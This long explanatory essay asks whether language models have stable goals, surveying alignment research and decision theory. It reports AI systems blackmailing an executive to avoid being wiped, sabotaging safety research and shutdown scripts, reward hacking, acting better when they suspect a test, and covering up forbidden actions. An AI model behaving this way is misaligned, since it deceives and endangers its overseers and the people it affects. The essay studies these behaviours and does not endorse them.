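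The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models that did not know about the prizes compared 8,400 pairs of work, one piece from each version, and judged which was better.

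| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference overall (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and they did not reliably improve any single model's work on any single task. Direct instructions to make an effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. These instructions lengthened essays by about 17 words on average, while preferred outcomes added less than one word.

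Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. Telling the models to make an effort improved their work, so they had not already been doing their best. Larger differences in utility did not tend to have more effect, which suggests that the differences were not simply too small. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

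The models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models not to support, and removed outright refusals before the comparison. The worse work therefore looks like the result of a specific aversion activated by harmful requests, rather than a general ranking of outcomes. This is closer to shard theory than to a single utility function, although a utility function that gave harmful outcomes extremely low values could produce the same result.

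Language models' preferences do sometimes predict their behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their stated preferences, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences perhaps carry over more easily to donation advice because giving advice about a charity is much like answering a question about which charity is better.

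Preferences inferred from a language model's answers to direct questions do not always carry over to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from such answers, then used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would end up with. How well they predicted the other player's winnings depended on the game and the model. Differences in foresight could not explain the errors, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

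In *do llms have desires*, a forum discussion of Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, a reader pointed out another study in which models' reports of their own motivation matched the tasks they chose. Someone replied that a model that reports liking a task may be predicting how well it will do, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome. This is a good reason to treat preferences for tasks separately from preferences for outcomes, since a model could be drawn to mathematics and still be indifferent to what results from its work.

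The simplest way to reconcile these results is to treat a question about preferences as another context. A model ranks outcomes consistently when asked what it prefers, but that ranking need not be active while it writes an essay. Similarly, rats with a new appetite for salt may rush to a lever that predicts salt without working any harder to get the salt.

The results could still be consistent with a single utility function if the models did not believe the prize was real. A model that thought the competition was fictional would have no reason to work harder for it, however strongly it preferred one outcome to another. The fact that the models did worse work for harmful causes doesn't show whether they believed in the prize, because a model may avoid helping such a cause whether or not it thinks the cause is real.

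## Experiments that change what a language model believes or how it interprets an event

Zhou and Ackerman's models might have written better essays if they had believed the prize was real. Testing this would require changing only that belief. Researchers have run several experiments of this kind, mostly to make models safer rather than to study their goals. Some change what an event means, for example by changing the reason a user wants faulty code. Others change what a model believes about its situation or about what AI systems are like.

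If a model behaves differently in one of these experiments, its goal may have changed, or it may be pursuing the same goal with a different belief. The mouse at the fork turned right both when its map was wrong and when it was full, but only being full changed how much it valued cheese. An instruction in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't change any goals that training stored in them, though it may affect which of those goals are active. Further training does change the parameters, so it could change the model's beliefs, its goals or both.

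### Insecure code for a security class

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models a little further, on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for programming. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model acts against what its developers intend.

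One comparison group learned from secure code, and another learned from insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither group became broadly misaligned.

The assistant in the second group also wrote insecure code, so practice at writing flaws can't be what made the first group malicious. The groups differ in what the code means for the person who receives it, because a flaw harms an unsuspecting programmer but helps a teacher who asked for one.

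A rough calculation shows how much the user's request could matter. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant in its examples is malicious. Suppose it also assigns a 50% chance that a malicious assistant deliberately puts a flaw in any given program, and a 1% chance that a well-meaning one does so by mistake. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.01 = 50, so after two of them malice is the more likely explanation. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would not change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it favours whatever makes the examples more probable.

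On this reading, the model has learned something about the assistant it plays, and it then plays that assistant in every context. This is hard to classify as a change of belief or a change of goal, because the model's belief about its own character guides its behavior as a goal would.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the classroom result into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) to request the trait they didn't want the model to learn. They then removed the prompt and tested the model's behavior.

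They first tried this on harmless traits, training GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When every example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. With no instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

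The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three sets of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made models misaligned, even though there is nothing evil about liking recorder solos. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the misalignment in every case, but the models still learned the narrow habit that the data taught.

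Control prompts tested whether any extra sentence would have this effect. One was worded much like an effective prompt about subtle errors in code, but said only that users often ask for code. Neither this prompt nor an irrelevant string of characters had any effect. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" had not worked before, but now it worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. Teaching the model that Alice writes in capitals had a weaker effect, and they don't know why.

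Their explanation is that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. For a choice between two responses, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the one in the training data, and $z$ the difference between their scores, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training reduces $-\ln p$, and the strength of its push on $z$ is

$$\left|\frac{d(-\ln p)}{dz}\right| = 1-p$$

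The push is 0.99 if the model would hardly ever answer in Spanish ($p = 0.01$), but only 0.05 if an instruction has already raised $p$ to 0.95.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a similar theory in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They assume that training moves a trait to whatever level the rewards or labels favour. If the labels favour flattering the user 90% of the time, a model that flatters 10% of the time must change a lot, but one that a prompt has already brought to 80% needs only a small change. They found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

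The theory fits emergent misalignment less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit misalignment in experiments on it, possibly because the original models refuse harmful requests. A prompt asking the model to play a villainous adviser did better, but it was the best of ten rewordings.

Tan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Their model learned to reward hack, which means getting reward in ways the developers didn't intend. It made programming tests pass without solving the problem. It then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt said that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but showed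 much less of the other misbehaviour.

So the same act, with the same reward, had different consequences depending on whether it broke a rule. A constant goal can explain this. If a model's goal is always to do what its users want, it can cheat with permission and remain the same kind of model, but cheating without permission pushes it towards becoming a different kind.

But inoculation may only tie the bad behaviour to a context. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts still brought out misalignment in their inoculated models, including a short one that only described the security of the model's code. Models trained on the educational examples showed a similar pattern. In the notation $U(s,c)$, the training data had changed $U$ for values of $c$ that the ordinary tests didn't include. This explanation fits the evidence better than a goal that never changed, though it is odd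 that a plain remark about code should be one of those contexts.

### Real or a test

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence about a model's beliefs. In one of its fictional scenarios, an AI agent has the goal of serving American interests and can read a company's email. It discovers that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him.

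Lynch and colleagues also sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by whether the model wrote that the scenario was real or that it was a test. It blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the scenario was real. An obvious interpretation is that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is watching.

The comparison can't establish this, because nobody assigned the model's beliefs. Whatever led the model to call the scenario a test may also have led it to refuse. Suppose that the model happens to reason carefully in half of 100 runs, and that believing the scenario is a test has no effect on what it does.

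| Kind of run | Says "test" | Says "real" | Blackmail rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 careful runs | 40 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 hasty runs | 10 | 40 | 60% |

Of the 50 runs in which the model writes "real", 25 (1 + 24) end in blackmail, or 50%. Of the 50 in which it writes "test", 10 (4 + 6) do, or 20%. The belief appears to have a large effect, although the example is constructed so that it has none. The causation could also be reversed, if a model that is already heading for blackmail is more likely to write that the danger is real.

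A model's writing does not always show what it believes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Sorting runs by whether the model wrote that it was being tested would have put these in the wrong group.

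A proper experiment would change the belief directly, and Anthropic has come close to this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that Sonnet had realised when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers then found patterns of internal activity that went with this realisation. When they suppressed these patterns while the model was running, a technique called steering, some of the misaligned behaviour came back.

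Hasty reasoning could explain the result for Opus 4, but it can't explain this one, because the researchers decided which runs had the belief. The steering may also have changed something else, such as the model's caution. Still, the trained parameters were the same with and without steering. The simplest account is that the model had a fixed disposition to behave better in tests, and its behaviour changed because the steering changed whether it believed it was being tested. That disposition might come from a wish to pass, or training might have taught good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

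Experiments of this sort are getting harder to do by reading what models write. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, but a comparison with runs in which the thought never came up would have only about 40 such runs in every thousand, and those would probably be unusual in other ways. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) adds that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

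### Which instruction comes first

In at least one experiment, apparent resistance to shutdown has a more ordinary explanation than the survival instinct many readers saw in it. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on.

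Google DeepMind's 2025 analysis *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to fetch problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would trigger the shutdown, so a model that complied couldn't submit anything. Google DeepMind ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem.

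| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

A run counted as a failure even if the model only tried to submit early, saved its results or looked at the shutdown script, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model fought back in the other 93% of runs. With the second version of the instructions, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing the answers it already had. With the third and fourth versions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be about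 0.3%.

Gemini sometimes suspected a test here too, wondering whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. Non-compliant runs with this suspicion fell from about 31% of all runs in the first version to about 14% in the second. Their share of non-compliant runs rose from 33% to 89% because far fewer runs were non-compliant in the second version.

This is perhaps the clearest case among the language model experiments of a belief changing while the goal stays the same. The parameters didn't change between versions, and a model that wants to do what the user most wants would behave this way once it learns which of two requests the user cares about more. The threat of replacement should have mattered to a model that valued its own survival, if it believed the threat.

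A reader of the analysis objected that the model still reasoned that shutdown would interfere with its goal, which is the reasoning that makes people worry about instrumental convergence. On this view, the clearer instruction outweighed that reasoning without removing it. Another commenter replied that a model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiment provides evidence only for the first reason.

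The last row of the table supports that reply. Once the answers are in, staying on no longer helps with the task, and the model stops resisting shutdown. But a weaker form of the objection still holds, because a model with longer tasks would have a reason to avoid shutdown more of the time. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* distinguishes the objectives a model pursues in one episode from the priorities that settle conflicts between its drives. In these terms, the clearer prompt set a priority that the first prompt had left unspecified.

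Ambiguity may not explain all of the resistance. In Palisade's *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's reasoning models often disobeyed even the most explicit instruction, which put allowing the shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction" and is hard to misread. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own, which also included an instruction to keep requesting problems after a shutdown notice. Some models may therefore have been unsure how to comply, as well as whether to comply.

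Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that the models' behaviour depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models obeyed it less when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put the most important instructions. A model whose only goal was to follow the highest-ranking instruction should have obeyed it more there. The behaviour is so sensitive to wording that it provides little evidence about any drive to survive, but that sensitivity also makes it hard to attribute a single goal of obedience to the models.

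### Documents about how AIs behave

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents changes a model's beliefs more permanently. Researchers use one language model to write thousands of news articles, stories or textbook chapters in which some claim is true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary text. If the claim is about how AI systems behave, the trained model may start to behave that way.

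OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens, or pieces of words) in which AIs faced a choice and did the right thing. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which AIs did the wrong thing, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

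The three copies scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but this order did not hold on less closely related tests. In most of the chat tests, the two copies that had read documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read none. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the copy that had read about good ones. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

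If the documents had given the models good or bad goals, the two sets should have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that both sets simply made AI safety a more prominent topic for the model. The models may instead have learned what fictional AIs do in certain dilemmas without applying it to themselves.

Anthropic got more encouraging results from documents about Claude in particular. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents discussing Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The constitution is Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user.

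Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude read the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and filled in what an AI would do from the science fiction in its original training data. They tested this by changing the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The name changed which character the model took itself to be, while the situation and the available actions stayed the same.

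In Hume's account, a belief doesn't motivate action without a desire. Learning that most burglars work at night, for example, doesn't make anyone want to burgle. A language model's beliefs can work differently because it starts out as a predictor of text. If it acts by predicting what a certain character would do next, then changing its beliefs about the character changes what it does, without a separate goal. The older version of active inference describes a hungry animal in a similar way, as one that keeps predicting a full stomach until it has one.

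But the prediction has to be about the model itself. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. A model can evidently learn what Claude values without fully adopting those values. This may be part of why OpenAI's documents, whose AI characters had names like Astra and Quill, had so little effect.

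The studies also differed in the training that came after the documents. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on harmlessness, and the benefit lasted, whereas the effects tended to disappear after OpenAI trained on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The results on blackmail were similar, with OpenAI's copy trained on documents about good AIs also doing best.

### Demonstrations and reasons

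Kutasov and colleagues had first tried to train good behaviour more directly. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling their tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not do so, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

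They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts again refused the bait, but was more likely to explain its refusal in terms of its values. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Because the AI did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, the improvement must have come from what it wrote about its choice, or from another difference in the quality of the responses. Repeating part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

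In the paper's most efficient dataset, a user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma, and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of this improved behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, training on these conversations about ethics was hardly better than no training. The rate of misbehaviour was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure.

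The model's explanations also changed. Before the training, a model that chose blackmail reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its goal, and that the stakes justified acting in a grey area. Afterwards, a model in the same position listed blackmail among its options, noted that it had the evidence to carry it out, and rejected it as coercion. Its reasoning still included nearly the same facts, including that it would cease to operate and that blackmail might prevent this, but it gave them different weight. This makes the experiment a better candidate for a changed goal than the shutdown experiment.

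The model's goals may have stayed constant, since the results don't rule out that it wanted to be a good assistant all along and has now learned what that involves. But the results are evidence against the model having learned only a rule about blackmail, because the advice never put the AI itself in such a position.

Fine-tuning on thousands of baited scenarios may also have taught models to recognise tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This objection applies less to the advice data, because the model trained on it did best on a broader automated audit, where the models trained on scenarios like the tests had improved less. OpenAI mentions the same worry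 about its own documents, which might make a model more aware of evaluations instead of better behaved.

Some of the original misbehaviour had a simpler cause. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to such chats and varied the system prompts, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request. An agent whose single goal was to avoid harm shouldn't need to see irrelevant tools in training to apply that goal when it has tools. It looks as though the earlier training had made good behaviour depend partly on the chat format.

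Seven months later, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same update mentions that Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that training directly on test-like scenarios generalises badly, so the two accounts differ only on how widely the better methods generalise. Lindsey's judgement deserves more weight on that question because it draws on what later models did in actual use, while the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used older and mostly smaller models in a limited set of scenarios. Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to extend that behaviour to more contexts than teaching actions does, but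 the model can still fail to act on those reasons in a context its training didn't cover.

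## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about beliefs and goals

To predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar context, an observer usually tries to infer its beliefs and goals from what it has already done. Experiments that change one belief at a time can help, but often the observer has only a record of choices. Since the 1930s, statisticians and economists have tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If someone would rather bet on rain than on dry weather, they presumably think rain is more likely.

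### Betting on the weather

Ruth thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, but she has plans for a dry day, so money is worth three times as much to her if it doesn't rain. Tom cares about money equally in any weather, but he thinks there is a 75% chance that it will stay dry. Someone offers them a bet that pays $r$ dollars if it rains and $d$ dollars if it doesn't. Its expected utility is

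$$\text{Ruth: } 0.5\,r + 0.5 \times 3d = 0.5\,r + 1.5\,d \qquad\quad \text{Tom: } 0.25\,r + 0.75\,d$$

Ruth's total is always twice Tom's, so they rank all such bets in the same order. For example, both are indifferent between $30 if it rains and $10 if it stays dry.

Decision theorists say that Ruth's utility is state-dependent, because the value of money to her depends on which state of the world turns out to be the real one. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. Let $\mu(s)$ be an agent's probability for state $s$, and $u_s$ its utility function in that state. For any other probabilities $\tilde\mu(s)$ that are all above zero, an agent with the utilities

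$$\tilde u_s = \alpha_s + \beta\,\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s$$

makes the same choices, where the $\alpha_s$ are any constants and $\beta$ is any positive number. The rule works because bets depend only on probability multiplied by utility, so halving one and doubling the other changes nothing. Someone who gave dry weather a 1% chance would also bet like Ruth if money mattered 297 times as much to them on a dry day. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) has a similar case, in which the same choices fit a 90% belief with equal stakes or a 10% belief with stakes 81 times higher in one state.

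In the notation $U(s,c)$, Ruth has a context-dependent utility function and Tom has a constant one, but an observer can't tell from any bet on the weather which of them is betting. A defender of constant utility functions can therefore explain Ruth's bets by attributing different beliefs to her, without describing the outcomes in more detail.

New evidence may not distinguish them either. Suppose they both see a barometer reading that is twice as common before dry days as before wet ones. Ruth's probability of dry weather rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and Tom's from 3/4 to 6/7, and both now weigh dry-weather money six times as heavily as rainy-weather money. But if a forecaster they trust completely tells them that the chance of dry weather is exactly 50%, Ruth will go back to weighing it three times as heavily and Tom will weigh the two equally. The difference also matters to a friend deciding whether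 to take an umbrella, because Ruth and Tom would give different forecasts.

### Bets on things the bettor cares about

Savage's theory assumes that money is worth the same in every state, but a person's bets can satisfy his axioms even when this is false. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers to work out from the surgeon's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chance is 50%. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, he will bet as if her chance were two in three. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will bet as if she were certain to survive. Both patterns of betting satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

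Other reactions do show up as inconsistent choices. Suppose that her death would make the surgeon more cautious, so that $x$ dollars would then be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. He can bet on her death, which he gives a 50% chance, or on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she survives. With a prize of $100 he prefers the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. An observer who saw both choices would know that he wasn't simply backing the likelier event. But the surgeon whose enjoyment is merely halved chooses consistently, so this test doesn't reveal that his bets are misleading too.

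The economist Robert Aumann raised a case like this in a letter to Savage, who replied that the problem was serious but that he was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

Tsakas's proposal is to ask for bets on something that the person doesn't care about. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness, and who would value money more if he recovered. The husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once it is settled whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he was given, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose that bets which count only if he recovers show that she would then think it 80% likely that he had the drug, and that bets which count only if he stays paralysed give 40%. If $q$ is her probability that he recovers, then

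$$0.8\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.5$$

so $q$ is 0.25. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial, is 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1.

The method fails if she thinks the drug does nothing, since both figures would then be 50% and any $q$ would fit. We also still have to assume something about what she wants, namely that she doesn't care which pill her husband took. This is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care whether he recovers, but it could be false if the drug had side effects.

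Baccelli argues that a complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. For example, an observer could ask Ruth and Tom how they would bet if they knew that the chance of rain was 50%. Their answers would differ, but the question is hypothetical. Some decision theorists have hoped to avoid such questions by studying people who can influence the event they are betting on. Baccelli (2019) replies that, in general, this influence is not enough to identify the bettors' beliefs.

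### Mistakes and simplicity

Ruth and Tom choose correctly, given what they believe and want. Real agents make mistakes in reasoning, so an observer has to infer those mistakes as well as the agents' beliefs and goals.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains an agent's policy $\pi$ by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the agent wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's biases and blind spots. A pair fits the agent if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

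An observer would normally deal with this by preferring the simplest explanation. Here are four explanations of a chess player who loses most games.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks for winning moves, but has certain blind spots |
| To lose | Does the reverse of what the planner above would do for any goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
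| Nothing | Makes these moves regardless of any goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and goal pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that can produce the player's moves needs only a line or two more to express either of the last two explanations. A player who wants exactly these moves has the same kind of utility function as Shah's twitching robot. The program for a player who wants to lose is only slightly longer than the one for a player who wants to win, because it just reverses both the goal and how the planner uses it, and the two reversals cancel out.

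The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than the last two, since it must also specify which features of the play are goals and which are mistakes. Suppose this takes 20 extra bits, and the observer halves an explanation's probability for each bit. The observer will then judge it about a million times more likely that the player wants exactly these moves than that the player wants to win.

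Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step, and support it by pointing to how complicated human irrationality is. In one experiment they cite, when people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, it changed how much they would pay for goods, and changed it more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include such details. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation shows that we can't reliably use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

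More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They point out that people nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, for example that a player who studies openings and looks miserable after losing wants to win. Robinson and Berridge made a similar assumption when they took certain facial reactions as a sign that a rat was enjoying salt. The assumption is reasonable, but they couldn't have deduced it from which levers the rat approached.

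### A medical AI in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the observer much more to work with. They assume that the agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, and that the observer can see how much utility each decision produces. They also assume that the agent is grounded in the environment where the observer watched it. This means that for every decision $d$,

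$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

where $V$ stands for all the variables that matter, $P_d$ gives their true probabilities after $d$, and $\hat P_d$ gives the probabilities in the agent's world model. A grounded agent is right about what each of its decisions leads to. It could have become so by trying them all many times.

Their example is an AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. The outcome has a utility of 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which can be 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is.

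| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 0 works for two of the five patient types and treatment 1 for three, so the AI chooses treatment 1. The hospital wants to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at 1. Types 1 and 4 already have that blood pressure, so their outcomes stay the same. But nobody has seen what happens to the other three types at a blood pressure of 1, so world models can differ in the outcomes they predict for them.

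| Patient type, blood pressure held at 1 | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. Both models fit everything anyone has observed, so watching the AI in the original hospital can't show which one it has, even though the observer knows the AI's goal, which is the same in both cases.

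### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to show that an agent will not make a certain decision $d^*$. In the simplest case, the agent learns nothing about the individual patient before it decides. Let $p_d$ be how often the new condition (here, a blood pressure of 1) occurred after decision $d$ in the old environment, and let $y_d$ be the average utility on those occasions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

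$$p_d\,y_d \;>\; p_{d^*}\,y_{d^*} + (1 - p_{d^*})$$

The left side is the value of $d$ in the worst case, where it fails everyone whose response to the new condition is unknown. The right side is the value of $d^*$ in the best case, where it works for all of these people. If the left side is larger, every grounded agent will avoid $d^*$. Otherwise, some world model that fits the observations makes $d^*$ at least as good as $d$.

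In the original hospital, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Depending on how the other 60% respond, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1, and from 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) to 0.8 (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Past behaviour gives the least guidance about conditions that used to be rare, because the rarer the condition was, the more patients' responses the agent has to guess. If 70% of patients had had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates among them, the worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.7 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. With these success rates, the observer can be sure only if more than two-thirds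 of patients had that blood pressure. Even if one treatment always worked at a blood pressure of 1 and the other never did, more than half of patients would need to have had it.

The observer can predict less if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that no observer can rule out any decision in this case, however much they have observed. It helps if both the AI and the observer learn how common each blood pressure is among the new patients, but in the paper's example the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

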